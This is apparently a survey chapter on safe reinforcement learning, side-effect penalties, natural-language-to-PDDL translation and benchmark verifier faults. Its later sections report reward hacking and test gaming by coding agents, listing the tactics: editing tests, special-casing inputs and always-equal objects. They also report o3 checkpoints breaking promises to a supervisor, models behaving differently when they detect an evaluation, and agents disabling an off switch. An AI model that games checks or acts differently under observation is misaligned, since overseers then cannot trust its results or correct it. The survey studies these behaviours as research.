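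In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on how far a policy can exceed its limits during training. Their method covers limits on the probability of a breach as well as on average costs. Each update follows the direction that improves reward as closely as possible while meeting a condition designed to keep the policy within the limit. If the initial policy is safe, then with high probability no later policy exceeds the limit by more than a certain margin. The margin shrinks as the agent collects more runs per update and as its estimates become less biased. A designer can tighten the limit by that margin so that, with the same probability, every policy meets the original limit.

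The guarantee requires many runs. Suppose the limit is a 5 percent chance of collision, and training takes 1,000 updates. To estimate that chance to within 1 percentage point at every update, with 95 percent confidence overall, the theorem's formula requires about 200,000 runs per update. Estimating how each parameter of the policy affects the chance takes still more runs. The researchers used a practical version, which doesn't meet all the theorem's assumptions, to train policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone, which flew between waypoints without collisions. Both policies worked on the real machines without further training.

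### Shields

For a worst-case limit, a designer can leave the learner as it is and add a shield to block its dangerous actions. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute the shield in advance, so that it works from the first step of training. The designer supplies a safety formula in temporal logic, meaning one whose violation always shows within finite time, and a simplified model of the environment. The construction has four steps:

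1. Translate the formula into an automaton that marks some states as unsafe.
2. Combine the automaton with the model into a game, in which the environment may respond in any way the model allows.
3. Remove the unsafe states, then every state from which the agent can't be sure of avoiding the removed ones, and repeat until nothing changes.
4. At each step of the real run, permit only actions that are certain to lead to a remaining state.

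The third step makes the shield act early. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which must brake long before it reaches the edge. In a simple version, the car changes its speed by at most 1 per step, then moves a number of squares equal to its new speed. At speed 3 it needs 3 squares to stop, since it covers 2, then 1, then 0. When the car is 6 squares from the edge, it may keep its speed or brake. When it is 5 squares away, keeping its speed would leave it 2 squares from the edge, too close to stop, so the shield permits only braking.

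A shield can act before the learner, giving it a list of safe actions, or after the learner, replacing an unsafe choice with a safe one. Either way, it interferes only when an action could lead to a breach, and the safety guarantee doesn't depend on how well the agent has learned.

The guarantee holds only if the model includes everything the real environment might do, though the model can be coarse. If the model covers only dry roads, the shield will let the car brake too late on ice. A designer can allow for ice everywhere, but then the shield slows the car on dry roads too. In the two-button problem from the previous section, a shield would help only if somebody already knew which button could open the trapdoor.

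### "Don't disturb" and "restore"

Costs and safety formulas cover only the harms that somebody thought to list. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, describe a robot that repairs a pothole and leaves a steamroller in the middle of a busy highway, and a software agent that frees disk space by deleting irreplaceable files. Both achieve their stated goals. Weld and Etzioni were asking what an agent *ought* to leave unchanged, whereas the frame problem concerned what an action does leave unchanged.

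They added two kinds of condition to a planning language. For every object that the statement C applies to:

- `dont-disturb(C)` means that if C is true at the start, it must remain true after every action.
- `restore(C)` means that if C is true at the start, it must be true again at the end, unless the goal itself requires otherwise.

The user's goal ranks between the two. An agent refuses an order that it can fulfil only by breaking a `dont-disturb` condition, but it will leave a mess if it can't fulfil the order otherwise. Both conditions concern only changes the agent makes. If a private file is already readable by everyone, the agent needn't protect it, but it must not expose others. A plan that does nothing therefore satisfies every `dont-disturb` condition, so any set of them is consistent.

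Suppose the condition is `dont-disturb(on-tape(f) or file(f))`, which means that each file must either exist on disk or have a backup. The planner considers deleting `paper.tex`, which has no backup. Before it adds the action, it tries four repairs:

- *Disavow*: accept the effect if it was already the case at the start. Here it wasn't, since the file exists.
- *Confront*: if the harmful effect happens only under some condition, make that condition false. Here the effect is unconditional.
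- *Evade*: make sure the rest of C remains true. The planner can add a step that copies the file to tape.
- *Refuse*: give up the action and look for another way to free the space.

For `restore`, the planner first finds a plan for the goal and then adds clean-up steps, such as recompressing any files it had to decompress. This can fail if the first plan makes a change that no later step can undo, even when another plan would have avoided the problem. Weld and Etzioni had no trouble with this in practice, because most actions in software and kitchens are reversible.

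The method relies on the strong assumptions that the agent knows everything about the initial state, that its actions have predictable effects, and that nobody else changes anything. Users still have to name the conditions. The short list is more general than a cost function for one task, but an agent told to protect only files can still delete a calendar entry.

### Penalizing side effects in general

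Later researchers looked for a penalty that needs no list. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

r(s, a) − β × d(s′; b).

Here s′ is the state after the action, b is a baseline state, d measures the difference between them, and β sets the weight of the penalty. They prefer a penalty to a strict ban because some tasks require irreversible changes, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. With a suitable β, the reward for making the omelette exceeds the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the benefit of saving a few seconds by walking through a vase is smaller than the penalty for breaking it.

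Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each state x in the set S of all states:

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0).

R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can certainly get from s to x and 0 if it can't. In the discounted version, it is smaller the longer the trip takes. Suppose a room has three vases, each whole or broken, which makes eight states. All eight are reachable at the start, but only four are once a vase is broken, so d is 0.5. With all three broken, d is 0.875. A simpler measure, which checks only whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives 1 in both cases, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the others. Under relative reachability, each further broken vase still increases d, but by half as much as the one before, so the incentive to spare the remaining vases weakens.

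Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalize the idea from reaching states to pursuing goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), uses a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could earn under auxiliary reward i after taking action a, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent maximizes

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

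This λ is a weight that the designer chooses, not the multiplier from the constrained problem. Suppose doing nothing leaves three auxiliary values at 100, 60 and 40, and breaking a vase changes them to 0, 60 and 45. The absolute changes add up to 105 and the original values to 200. With the paper's default λ of 0.67, the penalty for breaking the vase is 0.67 × 105/200, or about 0.35, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

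Random reward functions can help prevent side effects because different goals tend to need the same things. A broken machine hinders almost any goal that involves the factory. In small grid worlds, five random reward functions were enough to prevent side effects that none of them described.

### The choice of baseline

These penalties can themselves cause bad behaviour, depending on the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in two small worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person while the agent walks to its goal. In the other, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The results below are for discounted relative reachability:

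| Baseline | The agent compares the present with | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | the world as it was at the start | takes the dish off the belt | saves the vase |
| Inaction | the world if it had never acted | leaves the dish alone | saves the vase, then puts it back |
| Stepwise inaction | the world if it had skipped its last action | leaves the dish alone | saves the vase |

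With the starting state as baseline, the agent interferes with other people, because their eating the sushi is an irreversible change. Weld and Etzioni could use this baseline safely only because they assumed that nobody else acts. With the inaction baseline, the agent undoes the effect it was meant to achieve. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it lasts. An agent with no penalty behaved well most of the time in both worlds, so the penalty introduced these faults.

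The stepwise baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, removes both incentives by penalizing each action once, when it happens. It needs a correction for delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact after that action, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the new baseline, so the agent avoids the penalty. The correction is to simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on, and compare that with what would have happened if it had also skipped its last action. This requires a model of the environment.

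Doing nothing can also be a bad baseline for measuring side effects. On a winding road, a driver who does nothing crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent driving the car would therefore receive no penalty for spilling coffee in it, because the crash would have ruined the car anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but such defaults are hard to define for every task.

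Another choice is whether to penalize gains in ability as well as losses. AUP penalizes both, which can discourage an agent from disabling its off switch. Being switched off would reduce what the agent can achieve, so disabling the switch counts as a gain compared with doing nothing. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests with the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any change left it alone. However, penalizing gains also makes agents slower to make improvements that people want.

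### Side effects in SafeLife

Relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is impractical beyond small grids. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test and concluded that both measures needed more research before anyone could apply them to it. Its worlds follow Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns rewards for tasks such as building patterns or removing red cells. It can also destroy green cells, which don't affect its reward. The test measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent.

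Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied AUP to SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward. They trained a small neural network to compress what the agent saw during random exploration into one number, and used that number as the reward. They compared the result with plain PPO:

| Task | Side effects, relative to PPO | Reward, relative to PPO |
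|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A cruder method, which penalizes any change from the starting state, caused fewer side effects than AUP in two of the three tasks without random new cells, but earned less reward in all three. Little changes in those tasks unless the agent changes it, so the method penalizes nearly the same thing that the test measures. When new cells appeared at random, it usually earned no reward. AUP's advantage is therefore clearest where the world changes without the agent, which is also where a list of forbidden changes is hardest to write.

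Turner and colleagues tested the agents mostly on the worlds they had trained in, and side effects tended to increase with the number of different worlds. The weight of the penalty has to be chosen carefully, because the agent stopped moving when the weight was high. The penalty affects behavior only through what the agent learns, so the agent can still do serious damage during training.

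## Can people and language models write correct specifications?

The languages described so far are exact, but an exact text can still describe the wrong task. Somebody has to turn a wish in ordinary words into a PDDL file, a formula or a test program, and there are four standards for judging the result:

1. The text parses, so a program can read it.
2. A planner finds a plan for it.
3. It is equivalent to a reference text.
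4. It describes what the person wanted.

In the earlier delivery task, a file without the return road parses but has no plan. If the author mistakenly writes the goal as `(parcel-at box shop)`, a planner returns an empty plan, because the box is already at the shop. That file meets the first two standards but fails the third. If the customer needed the box by noon, even the reference fails the fourth, because it doesn't represent time.

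### From ordinary language to PDDL

In 2024, models often met the second standard but failed the third. *Planetarium* (2024), a benchmark for translating English into PDDL, reports that 94.4 percent of GPT-4o's outputs looked valid but only 24.8 percent were correct.

Newer models have nearly closed that gap on the same kind of problem. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave three models a domain file and an English description, and asked for the problem file. They accepted a file if it parsed, fitted the domain and led to a valid plan, and if a language model critic found no conflict with the description. A model whose file failed received the error reports and could try again, up to three attempts in total.

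The researchers then tested whether the problem in each file was equivalent to the one in its reference. A stricter test checked whether the two problems contained the same objects, facts, goals and quantities to optimize, ignoring the objects' names. Each row of the table covers about 60 problems, with no worked example in the prompt.

| Language | Model | Accepted | Equivalent to reference | Same content as reference |
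|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PDDL | GPT-4.1-mini | 50% | 27% | 20% |
| Plain PDDL | GPT-5.5 | 100% | 93% | 81% |
| Plain PDDL | Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 77% |
| PDDL 2.1 | GPT-4.1-mini | 50% | – | 0% |
| PDDL 2.1 | GPT-5.5 | 98% | – | 7% |
| PDDL 2.1 | Opus 4.7 | 93% | – | 25% |

All of Opus 4.7's plain PDDL files were equivalent to the references, even though nearly a quarter differed in content, so a mismatch in the last column can be harmless. The researchers had no equivalence test for PDDL 2.1, which adds numbers and durations, so we can't tell how many of the PDDL 2.1 mismatches are real errors.

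Some certainly are. One description asked for a rover to sample soil at a distant waypoint, send the data to a lander and recharge as few times as possible. GPT-4.1-mini's file included these lines:

```
(:init (at rover0 wp0) (at_soil_sample wp2)
       (= (energy rover0) 100) (= (recharges) 0) ...)
(:goal (communicated_soil_data wp2))
```

The file sets up a recharge counter but lacks the line that would make the planner minimize it, `(:metric minimize (recharges))`. Planners and plan checkers can't detect the omission, because a plan with ten recharges and a plan with none both reach the goal. The critic accepted the file too. When Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of the critic's verdicts by hand, they agreed with 13, about as many as expected by chance. The critic had accepted 3 unfaithful files and rejected 8 faithful ones. It was also GPT-4.1-mini, so a stronger model might do better.

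In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) came closer to the fourth standard by using goals people had written in their own words. Employees of the researchers' company wrote 90 goals, many of them for testing video games. Most of the goals came from people who had never used PDDL. The domain supplied could express only half of the goals, and for the rest, the right answer was to say that the goal couldn't be expressed. One such goal was "jump ten times" in a shooting game whose domain covers only weapons, ammunition and health. A PDDL expert reviewed any translation that didn't match a reference exactly.

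Six models from 2025 answered 92 to 96 percent correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best. Each model wrote a PDDL goal for 2 to 4 of the 45 goals that cannot be expressed in PDDL. They made this mistake more often with an earlier prompt that did not give reasons why a goal might be impossible to express.

The models had the easier part of the job because experts had already written the domains. Even so, their scores may overstate how much of the meaning they preserved. Balyo and colleagues list "Collect 40000 resources as fast as possible" as expressible, but they asked the models only for a goal clause, which can state the amount but not the need for speed. A translation could count as correct and still leave out part of the request, as the rover file did.

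Small open models do much worse without extra training. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on NL-PDDL-Bench, a collection of about 460,000 solvable problems with English descriptions. Between 70 and 85 percent of the models' files parsed, and a planner could solve only 10 to 38 percent of those. In a typical failure, the file left out a connection between two places, like the missing return road. Training on matched descriptions and files raised the solvable share for Llama 3.1 8B from 10 to 80 percent. Sending the planner's error messages back to the trained model added less than one percentage point, and such messages can't reveal a goal that is solvable but wrong.

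Benchmark designers can avoid this translation by writing the formal specification first and deriving the English from it, though this doesn't help someone who starts with a request in ordinary language. Jiang and colleagues generated their English descriptions from PDDL files with fixed templates. In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model create 300 household tasks for teams of agents, writing each PDDL goal first and deriving the instructions from it so that the two would match.

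### Can people check a formula?

Even if a program writes the formula, a person could read it and look for mistakes. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested how well people read and write linear temporal logic (LTL). The project began after a speaker at a research talk explained LTL incorrectly and the audience didn't notice. The participants were students who had recently studied LTL and researchers who had encountered it before.

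| Group | Wrong when writing LTL from English | Wrong when putting LTL into English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, a year later | 47% | 24% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out an "always" (`G`). For example, "once the alarm has sounded, the door stays locked" is `G (alarm → G locked)`, where the arrow means "if … then". Without the second `G`, the door may unlock as soon as the alarm stops. Many readers also believed that `a U b` can be true even if b never happens. They would think that `¬plant U office`, from the coffee errand, lets the robot stay away from the office forever.

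Other participants added an "always" where it didn't belong, as in `(G red) U ¬red`. By the definition of "until", this formula is true whenever the red light is off at the first step, although Greenman and colleagues, who are specialists, mistakenly call it unsatisfiable.

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested people on a task closer to what a robot's operator would have to do. The 62 participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification in signal temporal logic for the blue team's plans. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some such plans could lose, or no plan could meet it. Each person judged 30 cases and got 45 percent right on average. Half of the specifications guaranteed a win, so always giving that answer would have scored about 50 percent.

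People usually recognized specifications that guaranteed a win, but they usually misjudged those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan. Most participants preferred an English version of the formula, but neither the English version nor a decision tree significantly improved accuracy. The 13 people who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but they were as confident when wrong as when right.

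All the participants were new to the task and little depended on their answers, so trained inspectors might do better. Siu and colleagues recommend showing example runs next to a specification, and asking people to choose the valid specification from several candidates instead of approving a single one.

### How tasks for language-model agents are specified

Most tasks for today's language-model agents give the goal as an instruction in ordinary language, not as a formula. The rest of the task consists of a computer's starting state, a set of tools, limits on time and memory, and a program called a verifier, which inspects the result and returns "pass" or "fail". In some tasks, the verifier also reads the agent's messages and tool calls.

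SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding agents, takes its tasks from real software projects. The instruction is a report of a problem, and the starting state is the project's code just before its developers fixed the problem. The verifier runs tests that the old code fails and a correct fix should pass, and others that the old code passes and the new code must still pass. The agent doesn't see these tests.

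Such a task has two specifications, the instruction that the agent works from and the verifier that determines what counts as success. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) calls a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. A task can also be unfair because its budget is too small. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which describes the maintenance of the Terminal-Bench benchmark, requires that a known correct solution run reliably within that budget.

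### Correct work rejected, empty work accepted

Many verifiers reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes a task to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the instruction, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another task, the instruction describes one bug in a function, but the tests check the fixes for three. Dan and colleagues describe two agents that followed an instruction to use a directory's name and reported "Sample.app", which failed because the test required "Sample".

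Other verifiers accept work that does nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined τ-bench, in which an agent serves an airline's customers. Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The verifier checks that the database hasn't changed, so an agent that returns an empty reply also passes. Such an agent passed 38 percent of the airline tasks, compared with 35 percent for an agent based on GPT-4o. One of Dan and colleagues' tasks was to add a cache, which stores data for reuse. The tests covered only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stored anything passed.

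OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audits SWE-Gym, a set of coding tasks used to train agents. A faulty test there can penalize correct work during training.

| Tasks | Audit | Number examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | Zhu and colleagues | all | 38% accept doing nothing |
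| OSWorld, Chrome browser | Zhu and colleagues | 46 | 28% broken because websites had changed |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | 138 | 59% faulty |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI | 731 | 27% faulty according to AI agents and a researcher, 34% according to engineers |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Dan and colleagues | 731 | 66% repaired or removed |
| SWE-Gym | *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* | 2,265 | 48% reject a correct fix |

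OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 often failed, so they were more likely than average to be faulty. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16 percent of the full set of 500, which is a minimum because OpenAI did not examine the rest in this audit. Dan and colleagues' 66 percent includes 223 tasks in which they changed only the grading files, for instance to stop unrelated tests from running. Unstated requirements, contradictions and weak tests account for 190 tasks, or 26 percent, which is close to OpenAI's estimate. For the SWE-Gym figure, a coding agent had to demonstrate each suspected fault by writing a fix that followed the instruction and showing that the tests rejected it. Two families of models agreed on 963 of the 1,091 faulty tasks, and those 963 are 43 percent of all the tasks examined.

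Three experts carefully reviewed each of 1,699 problems to select the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. The later audit had an advantage because a strong model's failed attempts showed which tasks were suspicious. After that audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later withdrew the recommendation when it found the faults there.

Dan and colleagues used a stricter check for repaired instructions. An engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution wrote a program from the new instruction alone, and the repair counted only if that program passed the hidden tests. They confirmed that, for every task in the final set, the reference solution passes the tests and an empty change fails them. Claude Opus 5 then solved 99.4 percent of the 642 tasks. So very few of the tests can still reject all correct solutions, but a high score doesn't show that they reject wrong ones.

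Language models can also write verifiers. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a system that tells a model what evidence the verifier will receive. It also gives the model access to a library of rules that instructions often leave out, such as a requirement to ask for confirmation before making a refund. The model saw neither the solutions nor the official tests.

Zhang and colleagues measured how well their verifiers agreed with the official verdicts on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, after removing tasks whose official tests failed their checks. With the model GLM-5.2, their system scored 0.79 on customer-service tasks, 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified, 0.55 on scientific computing and 0.47 on Terminal-Bench. The same model in seven ordinary coding tools, all given the same description of what to write, scored between 0.16 and 0.73 on the customer-service tasks, so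 a verifier's quality depends on the tool that runs the model as well as on the model. The completed verifiers erred mainly by rejecting correct work. Zhang and colleagues also instruct the model to trust the final state over the agent's messages wherever both are relevant to a requirement, because an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without doing so.

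## What do agents do when the specification rewards the wrong thing?

A faulty test gives a misleading score. If developers train or instruct an agent to pass the test, the fault can also change what the agent does. In 2018, Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind proposed three terms for such cases. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, the design specification is what the designer writes down, and the revealed specification is what the agent does.

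*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) applies the terms to a robot that should move a mug quickly without breaking anything. The designer might write a formula that rewards the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalizes it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. A robot that delivers a cracked mug on time loses nothing under this formula. The paper also discusses a tool that Amazon built to rate job applicants. Amazon wanted high ratings for strong candidates, but it trained the tool on the résumés of people it had already hired. The tool gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

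### A boat that never finishes the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but they earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress. Clark and Amodei had assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced, but the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20 percent more on average than human players.

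Adding small rewards along the way, known as reward shaping, makes a distant goal easier to learn. DeepMind (2020) points out that these rewards can also change which policy is best, unless they are potential-based. A potential-based reward depends on changes in some fixed measure of the state, such as distance along the course. If the boat gains a point for every 10 metres forward and loses one for every 10 metres back, a full circle adds nothing to its score (ignoring discounting), whereas a target that reappears adds points on every lap.

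### When can an agent hack a written reward?

Reward hacking means doing well by the written reward and badly by the true one, which measures what the designer wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the value of policy π under the written reward and J₂(π) its value under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

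J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the written reward and lowers the true one. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable.

In one example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, who pays the robot only for the attic and the bedroom. As long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this payment scheme is unhackable, because any change in behavior that raises the robot's pay gains at least one paid room and loses at most the kitchen, so the owner is never worse off. If the owner pays only for the attic, the scheme is hackable, because the robot earns more by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, which are together worth more to the owner.

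Now suppose the robot can randomize its choices, and the owner again rewards it for cleaning the attic and the bedroom. The percentages below are its chances of cleaning each room.

| Policy | Attic | Bedroom | Kitchen | Written reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| After | 60% | 50% | 30% | 1.1 | 1.4 |

The change raises the written reward and lowers the true one, so the same pair of rewards has become hackable.

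Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens with nearly every pair of rewards. If the agent can use any stochastic policy, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant, giving every policy the same value, or if both rank all policies identically. As in the inspector's task, a policy's value is a sum of rewards weighted by visits, so we can picture a policy as a point whose coordinates are its visits to each combination of state and action, and a reward function as the direction in which value rises fastest. A policy that takes every action with some probability can move slightly in every direction the environment allows. If the two rewards point in different directions, some small move raises the policy's value under one and lowers it under the other. No such move exists if they point in the same direction, or if one is constant and so has no direction.

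If only a finite set of policies is considered, such as the deterministic policies of a finite environment, then for any true reward there is an unhackable written reward that isn't constant and doesn't rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. One can be found by changing the true reward gradually until it is about to reverse the order of two policies. At that point it ranks those two equal and hasn't reversed the order of any pair. Considering only policies that do well by the written reward, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't guarantee this, because both sets still allow small changes to a policy in every direction.

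A designer who doesn't know the true reward exactly can choose a hackable reward even when unhackable ones exist. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 each for the attic, bedroom and kitchen. If those rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, this reward is unhackable as long as the robot doesn't randomize. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the reward is hackable, because the robot gets more for the attic and bedroom together than for the kitchen alone, while the owner would rather have the kitchen.

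The definition is very strict. It counts a pair as hackable even if training would never lead the agent to the harmful change. It also counts harmless differences. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change instead would have a low written reward and a high true one, which Skalse and colleagues note is no cause for worry. They stress that a hackable reward doesn't guarantee hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimizing hand-made imperfect rewards led to hacking in 5 of 9 settings.

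*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) uses a more lenient test. A policy optimized for the written reward is hacking if its true reward is lower than that of a base policy, such as typical human driving. If the base is the first policy in the table, with a true reward of 1.5, a written reward for the attic and the bedroom passes the test, because every policy that maximizes it has a true reward of at least 2.

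### Tests that nobody can pass honestly

For coding agents, the tests often serve as the written reward. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents exploit tests by giving them tasks they can't pass honestly. A language model altered the tests for problems from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, to contradict the instructions. For example, an altered test for a function that recognizes prime numbers might require it to classify 7 as not prime. Some versions changed one expected answer, while others kept the original test and added a contradictory copy, so that no honest program could pass both.

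The agents could read and edit the tests and had up to ten attempts. They were instructed to follow the written description over the tests, not to edit the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Any pass therefore counts as cheating. For SWE-bench, the researchers also discarded altered tests that the original fix or an empty change could still pass.

GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer and on 54 percent of those with contradictory tests, but on only 2.9 percent of the LiveCodeBench problems with one changed answer. The agents used four methods:

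- editing the tests;
- adding an exception for the tested case, such as `if x == 7: return False`;
- returning an object that the computer treats as equal to anything;
- counting calls to a function, so that it can give different answers to the same question.

On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

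### The right reward and the wrong goal

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe agents that remain competent in new situations but pursue a goal that led to good results only in training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a game in which an agent is rewarded only for collecting a coin. During training, collecting the coin coincided with reaching the end of the level, and the agent learned to go to the end. In later levels where the coin was elsewhere, it still went to the end instead of to the coin.

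In the boat race, the ideal and design specifications differ, so a better reward would fix the boat's behaviour. In the coin game, the two specifications agree but the agent's behaviour departs from both, so the agent needs training levels with coins in other places.

Varied training may not help if a model has learned to do whatever its grader rewards, the grader being the program that scores its output. While the grader rewards the right things, such a model behaves just like one that wants what its developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking and measure it in three steps:

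1. Generate two large sets of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader prefers behaviour A and the developer prefers B. In the other, they have the opposite preferences.
2. Train one copy of the model on each set.
3. Give both copies the same task and compare how often they choose A.

A reward-seeking model chooses an action more often after reading in documents that the grader prefers it, even though the developer described in the same documents objects. Stating these preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model might recognize the test and change its behavior.

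The researchers first checked the method on three models that they had trained to please a grader, a user or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified whom each model was trying to please, except that the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

They then applied it to checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but can then complete the work only by using it. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

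| Checkpoint | Documents describe a grader that rewards completion | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it had read about the grader. The same trend appeared in trivial choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, but they resolved conflicts that didn't involve the grader much as earlier checkpoints had. The trend was weaker and less certain in two of the four main sets. The checkpoints lack the safety training of a finished product, so the figures don't apply to the o3 that OpenAI released.

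Training a model to exploit tests also seems to make it more reward-seeking in general. The open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred way of writing loops by an average of 33 percentage points, and a version trained to exploit tests shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift was 2 points without this training and 15 with it.

### Measurements from late 2026

Newer models cheat much less in some tests. One OpenAI evaluation gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorized target. According to OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

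A low cheating rate can also mean that the model has detected that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts agents to take a shortcut. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt opened by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. peralice spent a few days on this work, used a single environment, and calls it tentative.

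Anthropic's audit of the closely related Claude Mythos 5.2 supports the same conclusion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the model's system card, which reports that in 43 percent of audit transcripts, a judge found signs inside the model that it took the situation for a test and let this influence a choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 percent. cheema objects that the card barely indicates how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

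### Clearer instructions, hidden tests and a way to stop

Zhong and colleagues also measured what reduces cheating. In their loosest prompt, they asked the agent to follow the description and pass all the tests without modifying them. In the strictest, they told it to stop and explain if a test was flawed, and not to tailor its code to the tests. In a separate experiment, agents could end a task by asking for human intervention. The last four rows of the table concern a prompt against hacking and come from *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

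| Measure | Model | Impossible tasks | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt | GPT-5 | LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Strict prompt | GPT-5 | SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Strict prompt | Claude Opus 4.1 | SWE-bench | 55% | 50% |
| Asking for a human | GPT-5 | SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| Asking for a human | o3 | SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |
| Anti-hacking prompt | Claude Mythos Preview | coding | 37.5% | 20.0% |
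| Anti-hacking prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Anti-hacking prompt | Claude Mythos Preview | computer use | 13.3% | 3.8% |
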